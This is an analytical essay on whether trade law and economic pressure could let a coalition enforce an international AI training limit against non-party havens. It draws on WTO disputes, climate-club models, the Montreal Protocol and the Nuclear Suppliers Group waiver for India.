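Under Article I of the GATT, a government that gives an advantage to one country's products must immediately give the same advantage to like products from every WTO member. Two robots that do the same job are probably like products even if their makers trained the models in different places. Article XI forbids bans and quotas on both imports and exports. The robot ban would almost certainly breach both articles, and a ban on chip sales to a WTO member would breach Article XI, so the coalition would need an exception for each.

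Replacing the ban with an extra duty would avoid Article XI, but each member has also promised not to charge duties above certain maximum rates. In 2018 the United States put additional duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The panel that heard China's complaint found that these exceeded the maximum rates the United States had agreed to, and that exempting Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea broke the equal-treatment rule (WTO, 2022). A coalition that exempted friendly hosts from an AI duty would be open to the same complaint.

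A new dispute could show how panels treat a duty imposed because of a country's domestic conduct. At a WTO meeting on 24 November 2026, Brazil asked for a panel to review two American duties that cover most of its products, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). One is a 12.5% duty that followed an investigation into forced labour. The United States objected, so no panel was set up then.

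WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but that moratorium has lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. A government could now try to charge duties on AI services delivered online, if it could establish where they came from.

### Services and Argentina's list of tax havens

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) also requires equal treatment, but members open only the markets they have listed. These lists can commit a government to more than it intended. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with an online betting industry, complained about American laws against remote gambling. The United States said it had never meant to open that market. In 2005 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, decided that the American commitment on "other recreational services" covered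 gambling, and that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero.

Many governments have opened their markets for computer services, so a ban on buying computing from a haven could break the same rule. Refusing to sell cloud services to the haven is probably safer, because the agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers.

The closest precedent for penalising uncooperative states under the GATS is Panama's complaint about Argentina, which had applied eight sets of stricter rules to countries that did not cooperate on tax information. According to the WTO's *Argentina – Measures Relating to Trade in Goods and Services* (2016), Argentina taxed interest paid to lenders in those countries as though all of it were profit, but presumed that only 43% was profit for some lenders in cooperative countries. At a tax rate of 35%, the tax on $1 million of interest was $350,000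 for the first group and $150,500 for the second.

The WTO panel accepted in 2015 that penalties of this kind could be necessary to enforce Argentina's tax laws, but it ruled against Argentina because of how the country decided who counted as cooperative. A country could qualify merely by starting negotiations, and Argentina had moved Panama itself to the cooperative group although Panama had not agreed to share information. The blog post *WTO Panel Report on Argentine "Sanctions" Against Panama Tax Haven* (2015) points out that Panama won its small victory because Argentina had treated it too leniently.

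The Appellate Body then reversed the finding of unequal treatment because the panel had not properly established that the two groups' services were alike. It did not decide whether they were, and the law firm White & Case concluded that it was still unclear whether governments could penalise countries for withholding tax information. The article *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* defends the outcome but criticises the reasoning, and warns that it could lead to more litigation. But the Appellate Body rejected Panama's challenge to the finding that the penalties were necessary, which is useful to an AI coalition.

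The main risk for that coalition is a list that does not match how states behave. If the coalition certified an ally that refused inspections, a haven that also refused them could cite the ally's certificate as evidence of discrimination. The haven could also cite a certificate given to a state for promising to negotiate.

### The general exceptions

Both trade agreements allow governments to restrict trade when necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguise for protectionism. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, a panel weighs the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it limits trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

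Trager and colleagues think import and export controls would probably comply with trade law if they reduced the risks from AI and followed agreed international standards. That is plausible for a ban on robots that contain a dangerous model. It is less convincing for a tariff on all the host's exports, because taxing unrelated goods such as bananas reduces the risk only if it persuades the host's government to change its policy. The host could also point to milder alternatives, such as inspections or conditions on chip sales.

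Another exception, which Argentina used, covers measures that enforce a government's laws. But in a 2006 dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks, the Appellate Body held that this exception covers only the government's own laws, not another state's treaty obligations. A coalition member could therefore use it to stop its own companies from training abroad, but probably not to make a foreign government obey the AI treaty.

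#### Shrimp and turtles

A dispute over shrimp fishing shows how a coalition could defend certifying states. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which can drown in shrimp nets. In practice, most countries had to require the device that American boats used, a trapdoor that lets turtles escape, to be certified. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

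In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government could, in principle, make access to its market depend on another country's policies. It still ruled against the United States because of how the country had applied its ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The United States had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but others only about four months. It had negotiated a treaty to protect turtles with its neighbours without making a comparable effort elsewhere. It had also turned away shrimp caught with the required turtle excluder devices if they came from uncertified countries, and had refused certification without giving governments a hearing or written reasons.

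The United States kept the ban, but it began to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well, offered to negotiate with the Asian countries, and improved its procedures. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001.

An AI import ban could copy the revised turtle ban. Hosts could choose their own way of finding hidden clusters if it worked as well as the coalition's, and customs officers could admit robots from an uncertified host if their AI models came from a certified state. All applicants would get a hearing, written reasons and the same deadlines. The hurried American chip rule of November 2026 would be a poor example to follow. The turtle ban is an imperfect precedent because it relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, which does not require the government to show that its measure is necessary.

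#### Antigua's victory and what it collected

The gambling case also depended on equal treatment. The Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown it applied them evenly, because another law appeared to let American companies take online bets on horse races. A coalition that banned computing from a haven while letting its own companies exceed the training limit would probably lose for the same reason.

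Antigua won its case but gained almost nothing, because the United States did not open its market. Antigua asked for permission to impose penalties worth $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. Raising duties on American goods would mostly have hurt Antigua's own consumers, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. Antigua received final permission in January 2013 but does not seem to have used it. By the end of 2026, the permitted amount would add up to about $290 million. A small AI haven that won its case could expect similar trouble collecting from a large economy.

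### The national security exception

The GATT also lets a government take any action that it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations. The first two concern nuclear materials and military supplies. The third is the most relevant to an AI haven and covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A WTO panel first interpreted this exception in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Traffic had to enter through Belarus, and many goods needed special permission to cross. Russia argued that a panel could not review a security measure, and the United States supported this argument.

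The panel disagreed, finding that a government may decide whether an action is necessary but that a panel must decide whether an emergency exists. It cited an American delegate who helped negotiate the text in 1947 and warned that too wide an exception would permit "anything under the sun".

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defence, military interests or public order. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had met this definition since 2014, citing UN General Assembly resolutions and other countries' sanctions on Russia. It also found that Russia had acted during the emergency.

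Finally, the panel considered whether Russia was using the exception in good faith. A government has to say which essential interests it is protecting, and it must give more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict. Its measures must also have a plausible connection to those interests. Russia had said very little, but the panel accepted this because the conflict was obvious. Russia therefore won, although the panel had rejected its claim to be free from review.

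The United States lost on the same exception in the 2022 steel cases. In China's case, the United States cited concern at the G7 and the OECD about countries producing too much steel. The panel did not find that this amounted to an emergency in international relations. As 小林 explains in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, the panel required a situation at least comparable to war in gravity.

### Whether a covert training run is an emergency

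Suppose intelligence agencies discover that a host government is protecting a hidden cluster where a developer is training a forbidden model. The coalition bans the host's robots and computing services, and the host complains.

On a broad reading, this could be an emergency. The model might help its owner attack computer networks or design weapons, which would directly affect defence interests. The 2019 panel's definition includes "heightened tension or crisis", so fighting need not have started. The American negotiators of 1947 were thinking particularly of 1939 to 1941, when the United States strictly controlled its trade but was not yet at war. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a blog post, suggests that the definition might even have covered the tensions facing the United States when it imposed its steel duties. The post acknowledges that this may be a minority view,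 and the steel panels later rejected the American defence.

The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, submitted in one of the steel cases, proposed a still broader reading, in which the emergency determines when a government may act but not which security interests it may protect. On that view, a coalition might not need to show that the training run had caused the emergency.

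A narrow reading would exclude most training runs. Developers had already trained dozens of models above the draft treaty's limit by mid-2025, and no government treated those runs as comparable to war. The host would ask why the same computation was ordinary business in California but an emergency abroad. The G7 and OECD statements were not enough to justify the American steel duties, so joint declarations about the dangers of AI would probably not be enough either.

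The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail if the coalition can show only that somebody exceeded the limit. The coalition's case would be much stronger with evidence that the armed forces controlled the cluster, that the model had dangerous abilities, or that governments had put their own forces on alert. A General Assembly resolution would help, as one did for Russia. Sanctions by many countries might also help, although a panel could be suspicious if the coalition's own sanctions were the main evidence of a crisis.

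The coalition would also have to explain its security interests in some detail, because the situation would be far from open warfare. This could be difficult if the evidence came from spies, since the GATT lets governments withhold information for security reasons, but a panel might then have little basis for finding an emergency. Timing should be less of a problem. Even if the training run lasted only a week, the coalition could argue that the emergency continued for as long as the host kept the model.

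None of this would help against a host that merely fails to register its clusters. That failure is a lasting administrative weakness, and penalties for it would have to rely on the general exceptions.

The GATT separately allows states to act on their obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. If the Security Council ordered states to stop trading with a haven, the coalition would not have to prove an emergency, but any permanent member could veto such an order.

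### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

A government can put pressure on another without breaking any promise to it, for example by reducing aid, refusing visas to officials, cancelling summits, or no longer awarding contracts to companies that have no right to bid. International lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. The coalition could use retorsion against any haven, including one that never joined the treaty.

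Countries can often also withdraw trade benefits they grant voluntarily. Many rich countries charge lower duties on imports from poorer ones than WTO rules require, and can attach conditions if they treat countries in similar situations alike. In 2020 the European Union withdrew such benefits from about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to it because of human rights violations.

A countermeasure, by contrast, would normally be illegal, and international law excuses it only if the other state has already broken an obligation. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the injured state should normally demand that the other state stop the breach, and offer to negotiate, before it acts. Its response must not involve force. It must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible, and it must end when the other state complies.

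The training limit does not bind non-parties, so the coalition would have no ground under the treaty for countermeasures if one of them hosted a run the treaty forbids. It could instead invoke every state's general duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. That argument would be strong if a model trained in the haven had attacked foreign computer networks, but weak while the developer was still training it. A party that hides a forbidden run clearly breaches the treaty, and the coalition could suspend some of its own obligations in response.

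Even then, it is disputed whether a breach of an AI treaty could excuse a breach of WTO rules. WTO members have agreed to settle their trade complaints through the organization instead of retaliating on their own. When China answered the American steel duties with duties of its own, a WTO panel ruled against China, even though other panels had found the American duties illegal. The ruling was the first American win in this series of disputes after four losses, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

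### What a ruling is worth in late 2026

WTO rulings have lost much of their force because the Appellate Body has no members to hear cases. The European Union noted in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) that WTO members have had no guarantee of a binding decision with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to fill the vacancies. The United States blocked it again, saying the Appellate Body had invented obligations that members never accepted.

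A government that loses before a WTO panel can still appeal, but the appeals body has no judges, so the case stalls. The Wilson Center's *Recent WTO Ruling Against the United States Highlights Challenges in Dispute Resolution* calls this appealing "into the void". The United States appealed the steel rulings this way, putting the cases on hold indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. It had already said it would not remove the duties, the BBC reported in *WTO says Trump's US steel tariffs broke global trade rules*.

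Some members, including the European Union and China but not the United States, have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. A haven that joined them could therefore get a final ruling against Chinese or European penalties. If it won a ruling against American penalties, the United States could keep that ruling from becoming final by filing an appeal that no one would hear.

In practice, a small haven could not use the WTO to make the United States reopen its market, and Antigua's experience suggests that a working Appellate Body would make little difference. An adverse ruling could still damage the coalition. The OECD's campaign against tax havens lost American support after its targets had shown that the OECD treated them worse than its own members, and a panel report would give AI havens an official finding that the coalition did the same. Governments that disliked the penalties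 could also cite the report as a reason to stop applying them.

### Getting agreement in advance

The coalition could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking WTO members for a waiver. The Kimberley Process, an agreement to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies out of world trade, is a good precedent. Its participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside it, and in 2003 the WTO gave the participants that requested it a waiver for these bans. But WTO members normally decide by consensus, so one member friendly to a haven could block an AI waiver. Members have also had trouble agreeing on much else. Norway's ambassador told Trade β Blog, "Are we stuck? Yes," and said he was not really optimistic (*WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus*, 2026).

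Smaller groups of countries could write AI conditions into their own trade agreements. Southeast Asian countries plan to include AI provisions in a binding agreement on digital trade, according to Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), which summarises an article from Australia's Lowy Institute. Such an agreement could give members better market access than the WTO requires and withdraw the extra access from any member that stopped inspecting its data centres. Governments would know the penalty before they signed, and losing the extra access would not breach their basic WTO rights. This could work for a country like Malaysia, which has a lot of trade to protect, but a state that plans to attract business through its lack of rules would have little reason to sign.

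## Whether pressure works when some states never join

A coalition can withhold only what its own members sell or buy, so its power over a host depends on who has joined. As a rough rule, a host gives way when

*s* × *L* > *G*

Here *L* is what the host would lose each year if all its trading partners acted together, *s* is the coalition's share of what the host needs from them, and *G* is what the host gains each year from the data centre.

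Suppose a host exports $4 billion of goods a year, and a duty forces its exporters to cut their prices by 10% wherever it applies. If every buyer charged the duty, the host would lose $400 million a year. The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier leaves $224 million a year in the country, so the coalition must buy more than 56% of the exports for the host's loss to exceed its gain. A coalition that buys 75% can impose a loss of $300 million and should succeed. If a member that buys 25% drops out, the loss falls to $200 million and the host keeps the data centre. A host that had exempted the operator from tax would gain only $59 million, so a coalition that bought 15% of its exports could impose a larger loss.

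The host will also give a threat less weight if it doubts the coalition will carry it out. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the coalition will back down, it will treat the threatened $300 million loss as a $150 million loss, which is too little to change its mind.

### What one outside supplier changes

The rule assumes that the host cannot replace what the coalition withholds. Suppose a state-owned company in the host country would earn $200 million a year from a new data centre with 10,000 chips, and a forbidden tenant offers another $60 million. The coalition's members make 90% of the world's AI chips. Under the rule, they threaten a loss of 90% of the $200 million, or $180 million, which is three times the tenant's offer.

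But an outsider that makes the other 10% of chips has far more than 10,000 to sell. If its chips are slower, as China's are, the company's profit might fall by $50 million. The host then loses less than the tenant pays. Against this host, a coalition with 90% of the market is no stronger than one with 25% would be if nobody could replace the chips it withheld.

An outside buyer has a similar effect. If a 3% discount let exporters sell elsewhere all $3 billion of the goods they now sell to the 75% coalition, they would lose $90 million instead of $300 million. Small hosts are hard to isolate because one large outsider can meet all their needs. Bringing in the last big supplier therefore matters much more than adding ten more small members. FATF's 40 or so members can put pressure on so many other countries partly because they include most of the large financial centres.

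### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Climate economists have studied how a coalition can grow when countries benefit from staying out. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, so it would rather leave the cuts to others. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, shows that in a simple model with identical countries and no penalties for staying out, the only stable coalitions have two or three members.

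William Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from nonmembers. He considered taxing only the carbon emitted in making each product, but much of a country's pollution comes from things it doesn't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity. A ban on goods that contain a haven's AI would be weak for the same reason.

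He tested the club in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%.

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3 |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4 |

A small tariff on non-members is enough to sustain a climate club that requires little of its members. A higher carbon price makes joining more expensive but does not increase the penalty for staying out, so membership collapses. The penalty then shrinks because few countries are left to charge the tariff. An AI coalition with a training limit of 10^24 FLOP would require much more of host states than one with a limit of 10^27, and should expect more of them to refuse.

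In one of Nordhaus's examples, the incentive to join comes mostly from charging the tariff to outsiders. All the other high-income countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out. Of that, $36.7 billion would come from charging the tariff to the remaining outsiders. Without that gain, joining would leave it only $7.4 billion better off. A small host could not count on gaining much from charging the tariff, since its market is too small to force foreign sellers to lower their prices.

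Nordhaus also assumes that governments rewrite trade law to allow the tariff and that outsiders do not retaliate. An AI coalition could not rely on either assumption. If a large outsider retaliated, some members would lose money by enforcing the penalty and might leave.

A training limit may also be harder to spread than a carbon price. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, distinguishes treaties in which each new member encourages others to join from those in which it encourages them to wait. An AI agreement could do both. Each new member would increase the penalty for staying out, but would also leave developers with fewer places to go, so the remaining hosts could charge more. If the last haven earned an extra $200 million a year this way, its gain in the export example would rise to $424 million, and even a duty charged by every buyer would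 be too small to offset that gain.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty to both penalize outsiders and reach nearly universal membership. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. Under *Article 4* of the treaty, as published by UNEP, parties had to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties within a year after the treaty took effect in 1989, and had to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993.

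The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the parties also agreed to ban imports of six types of product containing CFCs or similar chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They dropped the idea in 1993 because tests would have been very expensive and often would have found nothing. Customs officers would have the same trouble telling whether a drug was designed by a forbidden AI model.

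Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could avoid the trade restrictions without joining if it met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. The draft AI agreement's ban on chip sales to non-parties has no such exemption. The Montreal restrictions could also apply to members. Under UNEP's text, a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

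South Korea is probably the best example of the ozone treaty's trade restrictions working. By 1990 it made 52% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used, up from 36% a year earlier, and it could probably have become self-sufficient, so refusing to sell it the chemicals would have achieved little. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992, perhaps partly to avoid a ban on goods made with CFCs. Nobody could have enforced that ban, and the parties gave up on it a year later.

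#### Why the parties added payments

The trade restrictions did not bring in India or China, which together had almost 40% of the world's population and expected to need many more refrigerators. Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply, but very few apart from Mexico joined before 1990. India and China made clear they would join only if they received enough financial help.

At a meeting in London that year, the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. The treaty's membership rose quickly and reached 163 by 1997. The 24 countries still outside had only about 120 million people between them.

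The OECD concludes that the fund brought in India and China, and that the trade restrictions then gave almost every other country a reason to follow. Each new member reduced the market open to outsiders, so the penalty for staying out grew with membership. But the OECD admits that nobody can separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the money. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) found little evidence that the behaviour of a country's largest trading partners influenced its decision to ratify, which is a good reason to doubt that trade pressure explains most of the membership.

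Some evidence from other treaties supports using trade restrictions. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental agreements and finds that those with more trade restrictions later attracted more members. In its main estimate, each additional restriction was associated with about 15% more new members. A related estimate shrinks by almost 40% after accounting for the size of the original members' economies, so large members may attract others with or without restrictions. Agreements that offered funding also attracted more members.

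The same paper describes an Atlantic tuna agreement whose members restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The affected shipowners pressed their governments to act, and several countries, including Belize, Honduras and Panama, reformed their fishing practices and joined. This is encouraging for an AI coalition because Panama's ship registry closely resembles an AI haven. But the fishing fleets needed to sell their catch to members, whereas a developer training a secret model may not need to sell anything.

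#### Differences from an AI agreement

CFCs turned out to be fairly easy to replace. The American manufacturer DuPont said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives, and many companies later switched faster and more cheaply than they had predicted. A developer who wants a more powerful model than the treaty allows has no comparable substitute.

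The Montreal Protocol could also tolerate delays and cheating. China's use of the main chemicals nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, which the ten-year delay allowed, and smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of banned chemicals a year. The ozone layer could still recover because total emissions were falling, but an AI coalition could hardly let a host train forbidden models for another ten years. The protocol had a more relevant success with relocation, as the OECD found very few cases of factories moving to non-parties to escape the controls, whereas bank deposits had readily moved between tax havens.

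A payment has to cover only the gap between what a host gains from a data centre and the loss the coalition can impose on it. If the host gains $224 million a year and the coalition can impose a loss of $200 million a year, a little over $24 million a year should be enough. Payments could be expensive if hosts demanded everything they would earn. Ignoring inflation, the $240 million in the first Montreal budget would cover about 13 months of what the host country keeps from the 100-megawatt example site.

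Nordhaus left payments between members out of his model because they can make a coalition unstable. If three countries share $300 million equally, two of them can agree to take $110 million each and leave the third with $80 million. The Montreal parties limited this kind of bargaining with a fixed test. A developing country qualified for help if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. An AI fund could use a similar test, perhaps based on national income and the number of chips in the country.

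### Three coalitions for an AI agreement

Any of three groups might try to enforce a training limit, and each would leave different suppliers outside.

| Coalition | What it controls | Who could still help a haven |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Both main sources of AI chips and the two largest national economies | Smugglers and smaller trading partners |
| United States and its allies | The best chips and the machines that make them | China |
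| Middle powers alone | Lithography machines and much of the advanced memory, plus chip factories if Taiwan joined | The United States and China |

Scher and colleagues think the United States and China together could bring in nearly every country. They expect other governments to join as they come to understand the risks of AI, and think the two countries could suppress development in any state that still refused. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement, adds that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. The agreement would give poorer members technical help and lower costs, and would ban imports of AI services from non-members.

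This forecast is plausible for commercial hosts, which would have no other large source of chips. It also fits the experience of the Montreal Protocol, under which penalties became more effective after the largest reluctant countries had joined. But it assumes that both governments fear superintelligence enough to enforce the agreement against friendly states and their own companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

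A coalition of the United States and its allies would have much less leverage over a host that could turn to China, unless the host sold most of its goods in Western markets. It would also be closing small havens while China trained whatever it liked, and companies in member countries would complain that they were losing business to Chinese competitors. Such a coalition might be able to enforce safety rules for data centres, but it probably could not sustain a halt.

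Middle powers have more leverage than their size suggests, because the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and South Korea could withhold memory chips. But withholding the machines would work slowly, and any country that withheld memory chips from American companies would risk retaliation from the United States, which may also guarantee its defence. These states might do better to use this leverage to bargain for an agreement that includes the two great powers. They could also enforce the limit in data centres on their own soil, many of which American companies operate.

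A strict training limit seems to need the United States, China and the few states that control the rest of the chip supply, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. These six governments could stop most new chips from reaching a haven. Trade penalties would need more members, including the European Union, because their effect depends on who buys the haven's exports.

### When a great power shelters the haven

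Even a coalition of this kind could fail if one of its leaders protected a haven. The MIRI team cites the crippling sanctions most countries imposed on North Korea as an example of how the world treats a state that acquires forbidden technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. China has voted for UN sanctions, yet it accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, so other countries can do little more economic damage without its help. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions. An AI haven with similar protection could survive even if every other country joined the coalition.

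A great power could also become a haven, and it would be far harder to pressure than a small state. In Nordhaus's example, if all the other rich countries charged the United States a 4% tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year, about 0.1% of its economy at the time. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model would readily accept that loss. China's losses from defecting would also fall as it learned to make more of its own advanced chips.

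The MIRI team recognises that a state might race for superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other governments would probably try to sabotage the project. If they were unsure of succeeding, they might abandon the agreement and restart their own training. In response, the draft proposes increasingly severe measures, from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware. These threats are believable against a small host, but using them against the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. Those two countries would each have to rely mainly on inspections and on the other's fear of a renewed race, and trade penalties could do little to strengthen that fear.

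### Research outside the agreement

A non-party with few chips could still become more dangerous by learning to use them better. Suppose an isolated state has 1,000 H100s and wants a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, training would take almost eight years. If the state's researchers reduced the computing needed by a factor of three each year, after three years they could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months.

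An isolated state would probably improve much more slowly. Recent progress has been fast because researchers around the world share many of their results and have large clusters for testing ideas. If the state reduced the requirement by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the run would still take 3.6 years if it began after three years of research, and about seven months if it began after ten. The MIRI team similarly expects that a state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

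Experienced researchers could shorten that time, and the MIRI team warns that even a few of them moving to a non-party could make a large difference. The draft would make it illegal for people and companies from member states to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to avoid the ban would risk arrest if they returned, and the coalition would pay for safer work for those who stayed. These measures might discourage many people, but they would not affect researchers who already lived in the non-party and never needed to leave. Such a state would also need to recruit fewer experts if it had AI systems that could do research.

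Discoveries made outside the agreement could also spread to secret developers inside it, because a better training method is much easier to smuggle than a chip. The coalition would then have to lower its limits for everyone. Under the draft, its technical body could do this immediately for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. But stricter limits would make membership more burdensome, and in Nordhaus's model countries start to stay out when that happens. The coalition therefore has good reason to recruit states with strong AI researchers early, even if they have very few chips.

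## Making exceptions for outsiders: nuclear suppliers and India

A coalition may want to trade with a non-party that it cannot persuade to join and would lose too much by isolating. Nuclear exporters had this problem with India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They refused it most nuclear trade for decades, then made an exception in 2008. Enough time has passed to judge what each side got from the exception.

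### The exporters' group and its 1992 rule

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, breaking promises to Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common conditions for their sales. The group now has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China.

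No treaty created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it has no secretariat or general budget. Members decide by consensus, and the rules are not legally binding, according to the group's website. Each government writes the rules into its own export law and decides on its own licences, so the group cannot stop a sale that a member is determined to make.

In 1992 the exporters agreed that inspecting only the imported reactor was no longer enough. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), they should not sell reactors, nuclear fuel or related technology to a "non-nuclear-weapon State" unless it lets the IAEA inspect all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a device before 1967, so this condition applied to India even though it had nuclear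 weapons. In practice, India could meet it only by opening its whole nuclear complex to inspectors.

The rule exempted supplies essential to the safety of existing reactors, as well as existing agreements and contracts. Russia began building two large reactors at Kudankulam in southern India in 2002 under a 1988 agreement.

Even with these gaps, the restrictions hurt India, which had little uranium of its own. Its reactors ran at an average of 40% of capacity in 2008, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. But India had tested more weapons in 1998 and showed no sign of giving them up. The exporters had held back its nuclear electricity programme for 34 years without getting the policy change they wanted, which is a fair argument for trying something else.

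### How the United States won the waiver

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civil nuclear trade between their countries. The United States then needed all 45 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time to agree to an exception for India.

Many supplier states disliked the American draft, and they proposed more than 50 amendments at a meeting in August 2008, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls to end trade if India tested again and to ban sales of technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, since both processes can produce material for bombs. India refused these conditions and demanded a "clean" exemption.

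More than a dozen countries, including China and Japan, were still resisting when the group met again on 4 September, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US-India nuclear agreement approved by 45-nation group*. *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* reported that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice made at least two dozen calls over two days. China apparently worked against the waiver behind the scenes, and Lewis (2008), an arms control researcher, wrote that Bush seems to have had to approach President Hu Jintao directly.

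Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. They gave way on 6 September, after India's foreign minister publicly repeated the country's promise not to test nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment counted only a dozen changes in the final text and called them superficial. One diplomat told Reuters that "a lot of us felt pressured to some extent" by the Americans.

The veto therefore protected the rule less than it appeared to, because small countries that cared about the rule would not block the most powerful member over it. If an AI coalition relies on consensus to prevent bad exceptions, its members could give in the same way when the United States or China wants an exception for a friendly country.

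### What India promised and what it kept

The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows exports only to Indian civil sites under IAEA inspection. It also records the commitments India had made, most of which did not restrict its weapons programme.

| India's undertaking | What India could still do |
|---|---|
| Separate its civil sites from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspection | Decide which sites were civil |
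| Give the IAEA wider powers to investigate civil sites | Keep inspectors out of its weapons programme |
| Continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests | Test again without automatically losing trade |
| Work towards a treaty ending production of bomb material | Produce the material until such a treaty exists |
| Follow the group's export rules and not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology | Keep and expand its own plants |

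The inspection agreement is unusually generous to India. Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), India adds sites to the inspection list "on the basis of its sole determination". According to Dawn's *Facts on India's N-plants*, the United States had wanted inspectors to cover India's breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium fuel than they use, but India refused.

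The agreement also records that India accepted inspections on the basis that it would get reliable access to foreign fuel and help in building a reserve to last the lifetime of its reactors. The preamble says India may take "corrective measures" to keep the reactors running if foreign supplies stop, but doesn't define them. It is unclear how far India could go, since the agreement's stated purpose is to stop inspected material from leaving civilian use at any time.

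### Whether the waiver brought India under the rules

The best evidence in favor of the waiver is the number of reactors that inspectors can now visit. Six were already covered by older arrangements or contracts, and India's plan added eight more by 2014. By July 2017 the 14 inspected reactors made up about 65% of the country's nuclear capacity and ran on imported uranium. India had a reason to open each reactor to inspection because it could get foreign fuel only for the reactors it opened.

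India has also kept to its moratorium on testing. The waiver is only part of the reason, because when the exporters approved it, India had already gone ten years without a test.

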